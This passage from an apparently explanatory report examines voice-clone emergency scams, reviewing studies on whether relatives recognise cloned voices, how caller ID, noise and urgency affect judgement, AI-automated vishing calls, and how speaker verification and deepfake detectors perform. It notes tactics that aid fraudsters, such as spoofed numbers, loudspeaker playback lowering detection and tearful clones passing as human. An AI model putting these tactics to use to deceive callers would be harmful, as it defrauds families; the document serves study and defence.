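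### Why the results disagree

The results conflict partly because the experiments measured different reactions. A listener can reject a clone as the wrong person, call it artificial or like it less than the original, and can have any one of these reactions without the others.

Clone quality accounts for much of the rest. A rough measure of quality is the share of clones that strangers accept as the right person, divided by the share of genuine clips they accept. In the 2021 experiment by Wenger and colleagues, strangers accepted 17.3% of the clones and 90.9% of the genuine pairs, a ratio of 0.19. In the 2025 experiment by Barrington and colleagues, the ratio was 0.83, using the median listener for each share. The strongest evidence that familiarity helps therefore comes from clones that strangers would usually not have accepted either.

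Familiarity may help less as clones improve, if a friend applies the tight threshold described in the chapter on familiar voices and a stranger applies a looser one. A poor clone may fool the stranger but not the friend, so familiarity helps a great deal. As the software improves, its clones fool the friend too. If so, the advantage found in 2021 should have shrunk by 2025, as the Spanish results suggest it did.

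Wenger and colleagues compare their survey with one from about six years earlier, which used a cruder program. People in the earlier survey spotted clones about 50% of the time whether or not they knew the speaker, although the threshold account predicts that those who knew the speaker would do much better. Wenger and colleagues suspect that by 2021 more people had heard of synthetic speech and were listening for it in famous voices. Their experiment partly supports this. When they told listeners that the survey included fake speech, the listeners became more sceptical of the clones, though among the famous speakers the change was statistically significant only for Trump.

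### Why a celebrity is a poor stand-in for a daughter

Most of the evidence on familiarity concerns famous people because they are easier to study. Researchers can download recordings of their voices and find hundreds of listeners who know them. To test relatives, a team has to recruit families, record each member, and make a new set of clones for every family.

An experiment on celebrities would miss almost entirely any advantage that relatives get from hearing someone in private. Fans know a celebrity's voice from speeches and interviews, the same kind of recording that researchers use to clone it. A mother also knows how her daughter sounds when she mumbles at breakfast or shouts up the stairs.

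Listeners also have expectations about what celebrities will say. Barrington and colleagues point out that politicians have characteristic cadences and topics, and that most people know their voices well, so results on political speeches are weak evidence about ordinary conversation. A listener can reject a fake president because of an implausible statement, but it is plausible that a daughter would call to say she has crashed the car.

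Some of the differences put the relative at a disadvantage. Many people know that fake celebrity clips circulate, and a volunteer in an experiment may be listening for one. A mother has usually had no such warning about her own child. Experiments with celebrity voices may therefore overestimate how suspicious a relative will be, even if they also underestimate how well she knows the voice.

Familiarity also comes in degrees. In the 2021 survey, "famous" meant that over 90% of listeners had heard the voice before, which is a low bar. When those listeners heard two genuine clips of a famous speaker, they judged them to be the same person only 76.4% of the time. The couples in the earlier chapter almost never failed to pick out their partner's unaltered voice. The tasks were different, but the wide gap suggests that knowing a voice from the news, such as Michelle Obama's, is closer to not knowing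 it than to knowing a partner's voice.

### What "it sounds like her" is worth

None of these experiments shows how much "it sounds like her" should raise anyone's belief that the caller is genuine, which is what a family most needs to know. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) provides enough data to calculate this for people who mostly don't know the speaker.

The researchers collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures. In each trial a listener heard a genuine clip of one person, then a beep, then a comparison clip, and answered "same" or "different". The clones came from a commercial system, Cartesia's Sonic 3. When the comparison clip was of a different person, they chose someone of the same sex, broad age group and accent group, so that none of these traits gave the answer away.

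Listeners answered "same" for 69% of genuine clips of the same person from another recording, 59% of clones of that person, and 26% of clips of somebody else. The 69% is low because the recordings came from different interviews and podcasts. When both clips came from a single recording, the figure was 91%.

A listener is thus about 2.7 times (0.69 / 0.26) as likely to say "It sounds like her" when the daughter is speaking as when another woman of similar age and accent is. Compared with a clone, the ratio is only about 1.2 (0.69 / 0.59). If the daughter and the other woman are equally likely before anyone speaks, hearing a voice that sounds like the daughter's raises the probability that it is her from 50% to 73%. If the alternative is a clone, the probability rises only to 54%.

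An answer of "different" is nearly as uninformative as "same". Listeners said "different" to 31% of the genuine recordings and 41% of the clones. If a voice is equally likely to be genuine or cloned, a listener's judgement that it sounds like someone else raises the probability of a clone from 50% to only about 57%.

The rough measure of clone quality is 0.86 here (59% divided by 69%), almost the same as in the experiment with ElevenLabs. In both experiments, strangers accepted a clone as the right person about 85% as often as they accepted a real recording of that person, even though different companies made the clones and the listeners had different tasks and recordings.

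The benchmark also shows how loosely listeners judge the identity of a voice they don't know. Tang and Groh blended the clones of two people in varying proportions. When the blend contained at most 10% of the right person, listeners answered "same" 24% of the time. They did so 37% of the time when it contained around half, and 50% of the time when it contained more than 90%. The share rose gradually, with no point at which listeners as a group switched from hearing one person to hearing the other.

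Most of these judgements came from people who didn't recognise the speaker. After each pair, Tang and Groh asked who the first speaker was, offering four names and "I don't know". Listeners chose the right name only 21.6% of the time, and some of those correct answers must have been guesses.

The paper's appendix separates the familiar cases, but only to check how well speaker-recognition software predicts the listeners' answers. It doesn't give the share of "same" answers from people who knew the voice, and the overall figure isn't enough to work it out. If people who recognised the speaker gave a fifth of the answers about clones, for example, the average of 59% could mean that they rejected every clone and the other listeners accepted 74%, or that they accepted every clone and the others accepted 49%. The researchers have released every judgement with a label for familiarity, so anyone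 could calculate the answer for public figures. The benchmark contains no private individuals, so the same calculation isn't possible for relatives. Only six of the 1,258 listeners who filled in its questionnaire were 65 or older, so it also provides little evidence about how well grandparents detect clones.

We can still work out what relatives' figures would have to be. The partners recognised each other's ordinary voices about 99% of the time, so we can assume that a mother accepts her real daughter's voice at that rate. We don't know what share of clones she would accept. The table starts from even odds that the voice is the daughter's or a clone.

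| Share of clones the mother accepts | Likelihood ratio of "it sounds like her" | Chance it is the daughter if it sounds like her | Chance it is a clone if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.2 | 54% | 94% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 66% | 98% |
| 10% | 9.9 | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 99 | 99% | 99% |

For recognition alone to make a mother 95% sure, she would have to reject about 95 of every 100 clones. No experiment has shown any group of listeners doing this with current software. Even with 2021 clones of two of the most recognisable voices in America, listeners clearly rejected the clone only 80% of the time. Another 16% of answers were "not sure", and a mother who is not sure has at least begun to doubt the voice.

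The right-hand column is much more encouraging. If a mother almost never fails to recognise her real daughter, then a voice that sounds wrong to her is strong evidence of a clone, even if most clones fool her. Familiarity may therefore be more useful for raising suspicion than for confirming identity. People who know a voice well should take the feeling "that isn't quite her" far more seriously than a stranger should, and trust the feeling "that's definitely her" much less than they are inclined to.

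A voice that sounds wrong is strong evidence of a clone only if listeners rarely reject the real voice. Partners recognised the real voice 99% of the time, but in easier conditions than a phone call. A daughter crying into a borrowed phone may not sound much like herself. If her mother fails to recognise the real voice in 20% of such calls and would reject half of all clones, a voice that sounds wrong to her raises the chance of a clone from 50% to only 71%.

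## What the call itself does to a listener's judgement

The estimate that a wrong-sounding voice is 71% likely to be a clone assumed that a clone and the real daughter were equally likely before anyone spoke. Hardly anyone answers the phone believing that. A mother may see her daughter's number on the screen, and nearly every call from that number has come from her daughter. If she puts the chance of fraud at 1% before she picks up, the same wrong-sounding voice raises it only to about 2.5%, so she could reasonably blame the connection.

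In most listening tests, by contrast, the volunteers knew that some of the voices were synthetic. They could concentrate, could often replay a clip, and lost nothing if they answered wrongly.

People who are not warned that a caller is an AI seem to find little wrong with it. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes an experiment on vishing, or phishing by voice call, in which participants talked to an AI-powered caller without knowing that it was one. Afterwards, 63% described their first impression of the caller as positive and fewer than 10% as negative, though about 24% found the voice or manner of speaking somewhat unusual. The caller was a stranger, so participants had no remembered voice to compare it with.

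### The name on the screen

Peter Ladefoged failed to recognise his own mother among 52 possible speakers, but when a phone displays "Sarah", the listener has only one candidate to consider. The listener just has to decide whether the voice is close enough to Sarah's, and will seldom rule her out from a few sobbed words. By spoofing caller ID, a fraudster can make a mother expect her daughter before he plays any sound.

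In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) tested the caller ID display on people who did not know they were in an experiment. Over one week in March 2017, an automatic dialler rang 3,000 staff at Arizona State University, 300 for each of ten versions of a scam. A recorded message claimed to come from either the tax authorities or the university, and asked the person to key in the last four digits of their Social Security number. The researchers counted people as "possibly tricked" if they entered digits and did not later say they had been unconvinced.

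In one version the phone displayed the name "W-2 Administration" (a W-2 is an American tax form), which the university's telephone office had added to its directory for the test. This version possibly tricked 31 of 300 people, compared with 21 of 300 who got the same message without a name. The abstract presents spoofed caller ID as a significant factor, but by the paper's own statistical test, chance could easily explain this difference. The results are consistent with anything from a slight drop in the scam's success rate to a doubling.

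Who the caller claimed to be mattered far more than whether the voice was human or synthetic. Messages about the university's own payroll and bonuses possibly tricked 39 of 600 people, while messages about federal taxes possibly tricked 3 of 600. The university messages also came from a local area code, which may have helped. The tax message possibly tricked 6 of 300 people when a person read it out and 2 of 300 when a synthesiser did, which was not a significant difference.

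The experiment probably understates the effect of a relative's number, because it used an office nobody had heard of, whereas a daughter's name has appeared on the phone hundreds of times. It still suggests that people judge a call largely by whether that caller would plausibly be ringing them about that matter, and it is easy to believe that a daughter in trouble would call.

### What a bad line hides

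A poor connection can hide the small flaws that clones sometimes have, such as a metallic edge or a clipped word ending. In *Human spoofing detection performance on degraded speech* (2021), Terblanche, Harrison and Gully asked people to imagine protecting a bank's phone system from fake voices. Each person rated 32 clips on a scale from "definitely synthesized" to "definitely human". Some clips were clean, while others had added restaurant noise or were altered to sound like a weak mobile signal or a video call losing data. The fakes came from three programs of different quality, all from 2019.

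The 165 listeners in the analysis were right only 56% of the time. In clean audio, they took the two weaker programs' speech for human about 20% of the time. Restaurant noise raised that to around 45%, and the weak mobile signal had a similar effect. Noise raised the rate much less for the best program, because listeners already took its clean speech for human about 80% of the time, as often as they did real recordings.

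A bad line therefore helps a crude fake more than it helps a good one. Current software makes far better speech than two of those three programs did, so a fraudster in 2026 has less need of noise to hide flaws in the voice.

The simulated video call had the opposite effect. Lost data made every voice sound more artificial, including the genuine ones, which the typical listener rated as human less than half the time. A daughter who really is stranded and calls over a hotel's weak wifi may therefore sound more like a machine than a clone does on a good line. Listening for artificial sounds would then lead her mother to make the more harmful mistake of dismissing a real call.

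On the simulated mobile calls, people over 50 judged best and those aged 18 to 34 worst, while the youngest group did best on the video calls. The researchers suggest that people judge better on the kind of call they use most. This is mildly encouraging for grandparents, but the fakes did not imitate anyone the listeners knew, so the test did not measure how well older people recognise a relative.

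### A second task

A parent on an emergency call is usually doing something else while the caller gives her instructions, such as looking for her car keys or trying to remember a bank balance. In the newsreader experiment by Gohsen and colleagues, the 30 listeners also judged clips while doing a second task. They watched digits that changed on a screen every 0.8 seconds and had to press a button whenever a 3 followed a 1.

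Listeners were right 66% of the time with the second task and 68% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 30 people, though, the experiment could have missed a true loss of about seven points. The effect may also have varied between people, because scores on the cloned clips were more spread out when listeners had to watch the digits.

Watching news footage while listening raised accuracy to 75%. Gohsen and colleagues suggest that the second task may have been too easy to matter, or that having something extra to look at helps some people concentrate. The listeners' ratings support the first idea, since only 11 of the 30 found it easier to listen without the digits, and six found it harder.

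This result shows that a mild distraction barely changes how well people detect cloned voices. It gives little idea of how well a mother would judge a call if she thought her daughter was being held at gunpoint, because the volunteers were calm and aged between 20 and 36.

### Urgent voices

A listening experiment is more like a real call when it uses scam scripts. For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote four scripts for the opening seconds of a scam call, about a bank, a tax problem, a lottery and a prize. Two American men recorded each script, once calmly and once urgently, and the commercial service Play.ht produced matching versions in two stock voices. The 22 listeners knew that the 16 clips included both human and AI voices, and answered "AI", "human" or "unsure".

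The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, with every "unsure" counted as a mistake. The researchers describe this as worse than guessing, but someone who answered "unsure" a quarter of the time and tossed a coin for the rest would get the same score. The researchers' other measure, which compares hits with false alarms, was about zero, meaning that the listeners could not tell the synthetic callers from the real ones. Listeners did better in most earlier tests, so the scam scripts may have made the task harder, though 16 clips and 22 people are too few to be sure.

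The listeners' explanations are more useful than their scores. They took "um", pauses and stumbles as signs of a real person, but the researchers had scripted the same stumbles for both the human and the AI voices. They also associated emotion with humans and flat delivery with machines. "Human" was the most common answer for all four urgent AI clips, compared with two of the four calm ones. That difference could be chance, but it fits the explanations. If it holds up, a sobbing clone is more likely to pass as human than a chatty one, because people still tend not to expect emotion from machines.

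Some listeners also relied on the caller's story, reasoning that because banks often use automated voices, this caller was probably automated. The same reasoning helps the fraudster on a family emergency call, since people don't expect a call from their daughter to be automated. Security awareness training did little to help. The roughly 41% of listeners who had taken part in a programme misjudged 9.6 of the 16 clips on average, compared with 10 for the whole group.

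No experiment has tested how people judge voices while terrified, because no ethics committee would let researchers frighten parents that badly. The scam may work even if fear doesn't affect hearing, since a mother who notices that the voice is slightly wrong may still think it safer to pay, and being rushed leaves her little time to think of another way to check.

### Calls from a cloned friend or relative

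*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), a paper from the New Security Paradigms Workshop, describes a simulated scam with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair volunteered their voice for cloning, and the other received a scam call in that voice from what appeared to be a trusted number. The researchers then collected accounts from both people and sorted what they said into recurring themes, a method called thematic analysis.

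They conclude that a familiar voice from a trusted number is highly persuasive in getting people to do what the caller asks. Both the people who took the calls and those who had lent their voices thought the scam would work especially well if the caller claimed a family emergency, such as a child held for ransom, a grandchild under arrest or a relative in a car accident. They saw no immediate defence except a secret word agreed in advance.

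This is the only study here in which people received a call in the cloned voice of someone they knew, and it is very small. Even if all seven people who took a call had done what the caller asked, the true rate among people like them could be as low as 59%. The participants did not get an emergency call, so their views on emergencies are informed guesses.

Everyone in the study also got the cloned voice and the trusted number together, so even a larger sample could not separate their effects. A text message from a friend's number might have worked nearly as well, and so might a call from that number by a stranger who blamed a cough for sounding different. The paper shows that the combination can persuade people who know the speaker, which the listening tests could only suggest.

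### The fraud before the clone

Fraudsters were taking money from grandparents by posing as their grandsons long before anyone could clone a voice. In the classic opening, a young man says "Grandma, it's me." If she answers "Michael?", he pretends to be Michael. In Japan the same trick became notorious in the early 2000s as *ore ore sagi*, the "it's me, it's me" fraud. The caller would often say he had a cold and had changed his phone number, to explain why his voice and number were unfamiliar.

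In these calls the victim supplies the name herself, and once she has said "Michael", she expects to hear him. If the caller sounds as if he has a cold or is crying, she is even more likely to mistake his voice for Michael's, much as people in the couples experiment often accepted their partner's voice after software had distorted it.

Some scam callers don't use the relative's voice. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026), a test for software that predicts where a scam call is heading, includes a sample dialogue in which the caller says he is from an "international finance center". He tells a parent that a gang is holding their son abroad and demands a million yuan at once. The parent doesn't hear the son, and has only the caller's word and the threat that the gang may hurt the boy.

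Canadians reported losing about twice as much a month to emergency scams in the first half of 2023 as in 2022, when few fraudsters could have cloned a voice from a few seconds of audio. Cloned voices may have made the calls more effective, but the rise could also have come from more gangs taking up the fraud or more victims reporting it. The figures don't record how many calls failed.

### When the voice belongs to nobody the listener knows

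The largest experiment on AI voice scams suggests that delivery matters more than whether the voice seems human. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,100 American adults and interviewed 12 more. Each survey participant heard or read one call, rated it, and said whether they would do what the caller asked. The calls covered five stories: a problem with a MasterCard, a problem with a Gmail account, an appeal for a donation, a police officer calling a grandmother, and a sister in distress. The voices came from six AI systems and, for comparison, from human speakers.

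Across all the stories, 16.5% of people said they would comply or were unsure. The rate was highest, at 36.1%, for the sister in distress, whose voice the researchers had cloned with ElevenLabs. With a human voice, it was 24.1% for the police call and 32.6% for the donation appeal.

So a cloned sister in tears did only slightly better than a human stranger collecting for charity. Because the cloned sister had a different script from the police officer, the 12-point gap between those two calls could come from the story, the acting or the voice. More importantly, the listeners didn't know the woman whose voice was cloned, so they had to imagine that she was their own sister or ignore the fact that she wasn't. The 36.1% therefore measures how well the story and its delivery work without any real recognition, and it is high for a stranger's voice.

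Heiding and colleagues also looked for what predicted compliance. Listeners rated how persuasive, trustworthy and human the caller seemed, and how they felt about the caller. Persuasiveness was the best predictor, whether people took the caller for a human or an AI. Listeners were poor at telling the two apart. They correctly identified AI voices about 70% of the time but human voices only 24% to 46% of the time, so they mostly suspected every voice of being AI. People who used AI often were no better at spotting it.

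The finding about persuasiveness is weaker than it sounds, because the same person rated the caller and then said whether she would comply, and somebody who has decided to send the money will probably rate the caller as persuasive. The four ratings also rose and fell together, which makes it hard to attribute her willingness to comply to any one of them. If a mother had heard her own daughter's voice, recognising it might have been what made the caller persuasive. The result does show that people can be willing to help a caller they believe to be a machine, at least in a survey where the money is imaginary.

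Heiding and colleagues see the main danger as AI making scams cheaper to run. They estimate that a human caller on American wages would lose $27 an hour on such scams, while three of the AI systems would earn between $1 and $3 an hour. Many fraudsters work for far less than American wages, so the true gap is probably smaller. A family emergency scam also requires someone to find a recording of a particular relative. Automation could still bring the fraud to many families who would not have been worth a human caller's time, even if each call were no more convincing than before.

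### What a recognised voice might add

A simple argument against all this is that a mother who doesn't recognise the voice has a reason to doubt the call, and a clone removes that reason. In the benchmark by Tang and Groh, listeners who mostly didn't know the speaker mistook a clone for the speaker more than twice as often as they mistook another person of similar age and accent for them. Cloning should make a bigger difference with a close relative's voice, because people who know a voice well almost never mistake a stranger's voice for it in calm conditions.

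A familiar-sounding voice may also earn trust without the listener deciding whose it is. Kimberly Hyun of the University of Cincinnati led a study in the *Journal of Marketing Research* of vocal timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices of the same pitch and loudness. According to the university's *AI can clone your voice. Why that’s powerful — and dangerous* (2026), her team used software to compare voices in more than 7,000 pitches on *Shark Tank*, a television programme in which people ask investors for money, and found that pitches did better when the speaker's timbre was closer to the investor's.

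The researchers also looked at more than 2,000 campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They couldn't record the backers, so they measured how close each speaker was to an average voice. Campaigns with more average voices raised more. Television pitches and fundraising videos differ in many ways besides timbre, so the experiments are better evidence. In four of them, people listened to advertisements and trusted speakers more when the speakers' voices resembled their own.

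The university's account extends this to voices that sound like people we know and trust, including a scammer's imitation of a loved one. The experiments didn't test that; they measured likeness to the listener's own voice. But relatives tend to sound alike, so a clone of a daughter's voice will often resemble her mother's too, and the mother might trust it a little more for that reason.

How much the voice would sway a listener on an emergency call depends on what else she has to go on. In her 2023 doctoral dissertation, *A Threat or a Promise?*, an earlier version of the research, Hyun found that an average voice helped a Kickstarter campaign less when the site's staff had endorsed the campaign. She said in Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) that similarity matters most when people have no other way to evaluate what they hear. If so, the sound of the voice might matter more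 when the screen shows an unknown number than when it shows a trusted one.

*Digital Lyrebirds* describes experiments with actual clones, again of the listener's own voice. Participants played an investment game in which they decided whether to trust a partner with money in the hope of getting some back. The partner was an AI agent, and people trusted it more when it spoke in a clone of their own voice. The researchers found no evidence that disclosing the use of AI weakened this effect. The clone seemed to work partly by making the partner feel similar to the player, and it worked better when the audio was clearer.

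If a clone can raise trust in someone who knows it is a machine, telling people about voice cloning may not remove all of its influence. But the players had no reason to stop trusting a partner because it was artificial, since the game didn't require a human partner. An emergency call does depend on the caller being a real person. A mother who learns that the voice is synthetic knows that her daughter isn't calling for help, however warm the voice makes her feel.

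On present evidence, the story is the main reason people consider paying, and the cloned voice mainly keeps them from backing out. If so, clones would matter most with people who would have hung up on the older scam because the caller didn't sound like their relative. They would make less difference with a grandmother who would have taken the caller for her grandson anyway and supplied his name herself.

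### An experiment that would separate the two

To test this, researchers would have to change only the voice. Suppose several hundred parents agree to receive one simulated scam call in the next six months, without knowing when it will come or what it will be about. Their adult children give recordings and promise not to tell. The caller asks for something minor, such as money for a tow truck, and before anyone can pay, the researchers reveal that the call was simulated.

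Every parent hears the same script in a randomly assigned voice: a clone of their own child, a clone of someone else's child of the same sex, age and accent, or a stranger who claims to be with the child. If the story alone persuades parents, the three groups should agree to pay about equally often. If recognising the voice lowers doubt, parents who hear their own child should agree more often than the others, and the gap should be wider among those who talk to their child every day.

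Researchers would also randomly assign whether the screen shows the child's number or an unknown one. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* always combined the voice with the trusted number, so varying the number would show what each adds without the other. Researchers should record what the parents do, such as whether they hang up or try to reach the child another way, and how long they take. Asking them afterwards how persuasive the caller was would bring back the circularity in the survey.

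Such an experiment would have to be far larger than anything done so far with familiar voices. If the stranger's voice persuaded 24% of parents and the clone 36%, two figures borrowed from the survey, researchers would need about 225 parents in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only seven people have taken such calls so far. The researchers would also have to deal with complaints. When Tu and colleagues called the university's staff without asking them first, the ethics board halted the calls for about 12 hours while it reviewed the objections, even though the calls were only about tax forms and pay.

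## Checking the call with detection software

A program on a mother's phone would analyse a call the same way whether or not she was frightened. Three kinds could help her. Speaker verification compares the voice with a stored sample of a named person's voice to check whether they match. A deepfake detector checks whether speech is synthetic, whoever it sounds like. A scam detector checks the words for signs of fraud, such as a demand for immediate payment.

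Deborah Del Mastro's call would have given each kind of software different material. Speaker verification would probably have accepted the voice as her daughter's if it was a good clone. A deepfake detector would have had perhaps two dozen tearful words of that voice to analyse. If the men on the rest of the call used their own voices, the detector would have correctly classified them as human. A scam detector could have analysed more than five hours of strangers demanding money.

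### Why a good clone passes speaker verification

To use speaker verification, a family would first store a recording of the daughter. The software turns it into a speaker embedding, the same kind of numerical summary that cloning programs start from. When someone calls, the software makes a second embedding from the caller's speech and compares the two, usually by their cosine similarity, *c* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), where *a* and *b* are the embeddings. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. The software accepts the caller if *c* is above a threshold.

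A stranger's voice would score highly only by chance, but a clone is made to sound like the daughter. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*. They set a verification model's threshold so strictly that it accepted the wrong person only 0.01% of the time, then cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three free programs, using 20 minutes of each person's speech. The model accepted 82.7% of the clones from the most successful program and 43.1% from the least successful, which is still about 4,300 times the rate for other people's voices.

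The paper's abstract refers to commercial verification systems, but its experiment used a single research model. The clones were also made from twenty minutes of speech, far more than a fraudster would get from a birthday toast, so clones made from a short clip might do worse. However, the commercial forensic program that Roegner and colleagues tested accepted 45 of 60 clones when it had four genuine recordings for comparison.

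Better speaker recognition will not necessarily solve the problem. Most verification software is trained on recordings labelled with the speaker's name, so it learns to ignore differences between recordings of the same person. Tang and Groh therefore expect a bank's system to accept clones of a customer, including some that people would think were someone else. When they compared 11 speech models with the answers their listeners gave, a model with a 12% error rate at recognising speakers predicted those answers as well as models with error rates below 2%. They suggest training software on listeners' judgements instead. That could catch a clone that sounds slightly wrong to people, but would be less useful against one that sounds right.

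### People and detectors on the same clips

A deepfake detector doesn't need a sample of the daughter's voice. In a common design, which Hong and colleagues also used, one neural network first learns general patterns of speech from hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings. A second network then learns from labelled examples which of those patterns separate real speech from synthetic speech. Some of these patterns, such as distorted formants, are left by the vocoder, the program that produces the final sound. The detector scores each clip and flags it if the score passes a threshold.

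Müller and Choong ran a detector on the same clips that people judged in their online game. The players were right 68.7% of the time and the detector 94.5%. The detector exceeded 99% on four of the ten families of synthesis software, but it was weakest, at 83.7%, on the family that includes VALL-E. That model can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio, so it would suit a fraudster with only a short clip.

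The team built its own detector and trained it partly on public data. The game's clips also came from public collections, so the detector may have learned from similar ones. Earlier comparisons of people and detectors were less one-sided. Sun and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which both tended to fail on the same kinds of fakes, and a 2024 study in which people accepted genuine speech more often than several detectors did and caught some robotic clips that the detectors missed.

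Independent testing shows that detectors differ widely in accuracy. Podonos, a company that evaluates voice software, keeps the answers to its test secret so that developers can't tune their products to them. The test has 4,524 English clips, averaging 4.8 seconds. Half are genuine, and the fakes come from about 25 speech programs. Four of the 16 detectors compared in Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* exceeded 95% accuracy. By the end of October 2026, the list had grown to 28 detectors, 13 of which had reached 95%, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026).

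The three work for Neural Defend, whose detectors tied for first place with three errors each. Other commercial products did badly. Hive missed 30.5% of the fakes, and Reality Defender wrongly flagged 53.7% of the genuine recordings it accepted for analysis. Nine of the 11 detectors that anyone can download scored between 47.6% and 62.9%, where guessing would score about 50%. One labelled every clip as fake. A family that installs a free detector may get no protection.

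Even the top scores are weak evidence of how well a detector would work on a telephone call. The genuine clips come from three public collections of people reading aloud, and a developer could have trained a detector on those same recordings. Most vendors run the test on their own computers, send Podonos the answers and see their score before deciding whether to publish it. Podonos has made versions of the clips that imitate landline and mobile calls, but had published no results for them when Selvarajan and colleagues wrote.

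### New cloning programs and real calls

Detectors learn the flaws of the programs that produced their training clips, but a fraudster can use a newer program. Hong and colleagues trained a detector on clips from three programs and got an equal error rate (the point where misses and false alarms are equally common) of 0.83% on new speech from the same three. The rate rose to 24.84% on clips from eight other programs, though this figure is rough because the test had only 326 clips. Errors were concentrated among programs that reproduce natural rhythm and breathing well, and among those whose kinds of flaws were absent from the detector's training clips.

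Background noise raised the same detector's error rate to 16.24%, but training it on clips with added noise cut this to 2.55%. Noise is easier to prepare for than a new cloning program, because developers can add noise to existing clips but can't collect clips from a program that doesn't exist yet.

*AT-ADD* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, run as a public competition. Entrants trained their detectors on speech from 20 programs, and the detectors then had to identify fakes made by other methods. The genuine speech came from sources including phones, cars and smart glasses, and the organisers changed the speed, volume or sound quality of some clips.

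The organisers scored each detector by its average F1 for real and fake speech. The F1 for fake speech, for example, is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of flagged clips that really are fake and *R* is the share of fakes that the detector flags. Their own best detector scored 99.70% on familiar programs and 76.73% on the final test. The winning entry reached 90.71%. Because entrants could train only on the supplied clips, a company with more data might do better.

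Detectors also perform poorly on fakes from outside the laboratory. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) describes Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that people had circulated on social media or submitted to detection websites. On this collection, leading detectors' scores for ranking fakes above genuine clips were about half of their scores on earlier benchmarks.

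Calling apps change the sound further by suppressing noise, cancelling echoes and compressing speech, which keeps the words clear but can remove the fine detail that a detector relies on. In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) sent real and synthetic speech through seven services, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram, and recorded what arrived. A detector trained only on the original clips had an equal error rate of 5.42% on such clips and 13.79% on transmitted ones, with a range of 6.79% to 20.40% depending on the service. Detectors trained on older public collections had overall error rates between 34% and 50%. Training on transmitted speech lowered the error rate on calls to 8.35%, and also teaching the detector to treat the original and transmitted versions of a sound alike lowered it to 6.77%.

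Compression could also make genuine speech look fake. Some newer compression methods use a neural network to rebuild the voice at the receiving end, and cloning programs often contain the same kind of network. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that a detector that learns to associate the traces this network leaves with fakes may flag a real person's voice message.

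*On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, reports the closest test to a fraudulent phone call. Eighty people called a staged bank call centre, sometimes as genuine customers and sometimes as fraudsters using synthetic voices, which they either fed directly into the phone or played through a loudspeaker. When set to flag 1% of genuine calls, the detector caught 88.2% of the voices fed directly into the phone but only 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. A fraudster can therefore make detection less likely, even unintentionally, by holding a speaker up to the phone.

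A flag from this detector is still much stronger evidence than a listener's suspicion. Even with a loudspeaker, a fake was about 76 times as likely as a genuine call to trigger it (0.763 / 0.01). In Barrington and colleagues' experiment, where people judged ElevenLabs clones by ear, a clone was only about 1.9 times as likely as a real voice to be called fake. The two tests used different fakes, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

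The results for telephone audio are averages over clips containing 2 to 15 seconds of speech. In a family emergency call, the relative's voice may last only a moment before a stranger takes over, so a detector would often have to work with clips near the 2-second end of that range. It would also have to detect the change of speaker, because a long stretch of the stranger's real voice could otherwise outweigh a few cloned words.

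### One cloned call in ten thousand

If a detector checks every call, most of its alarms will be false even if it is accurate, because cloned calls are rare. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 calls that sound like a relative uses a clone, and that the detector misclassifies 5.5% of both genuine and cloned calls. In 10,000 such calls, it would raise about 550 false alarms for roughly one cloned call.

Both numbers are assumptions. The first is a guess, since the official figures count complaints and losses, not calls. The second comes from the 94.5% accuracy that Müller and Choong report. They don't give a separate false alarm rate, so the errors may not divide evenly between false alarms and missed clones. Accuracy would probably also be lower on a telephone.

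Of 10,000 such calls, one uses a clone, and the detector has a 94.5% chance of flagging it. It also flags 5.5% of the 9,999 genuine calls, or about 550. The chance that a flagged call is a clone is therefore 0.945 / 551, or about 1 in 580.

A household that gets three calls a day from relatives would get 10,000 in about nine years. On these assumptions, one of those calls would be cloned, and the household would get more than one false alarm a week. By the time the cloned call came, they would probably be ignoring the alarm. The true rate of cloned calls is probably lower than 1 in 10,000, which would make any given alarm even less likely to be correct.

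A flagged call is more likely to be a clone if the software checks the voice only after the caller urgently asks for money. If every cloned call includes such a request and 1 in 200 genuine calls does too, which is another guess, the detector analyses about 51 of the same 10,000 calls, including the one that uses a clone. It flags two or three of the genuine calls and probably the clone, so about one flagged call in four is a clone.

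The table compares this detector with the one that Delgado and colleagues tested, using its results for voices played through a loudspeaker.

| Detector | When it runs | Flagged calls per 10,000 | Share of flagged calls that are clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 5.5% of the time in each direction | Every call | 551 | 0.17% |
| Wrong 5.5% of the time in each direction | After an urgent request for money | 3.7 | 26% |
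| Catches 76.3% of clones, flags 1% of genuine calls | Every call | 101 | 0.76% |
| Catches 76.3% of clones, flags 1% of genuine calls | After an urgent request for money | 1.3 | 60% |

Checking a call only after the caller asks for money makes an alarm more reliable, and by far more than switching to the better detector does. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because genuine emergencies often involve bad connections and distressed voices, which could cause more false alarms. If the detector missed 13.79% of clones and flagged 13.79% of real voices, as it did after transmission through calling apps, only about one in nine flagged requests would come from a clone.

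Even in the best case in the table, 40% of the alarms would be about a relative who really needs help. A mother who hung up at every alarm would leave her daughter without help in many of those cases, so she should respond to an alarm by checking another way, such as calling her daughter's usual number.

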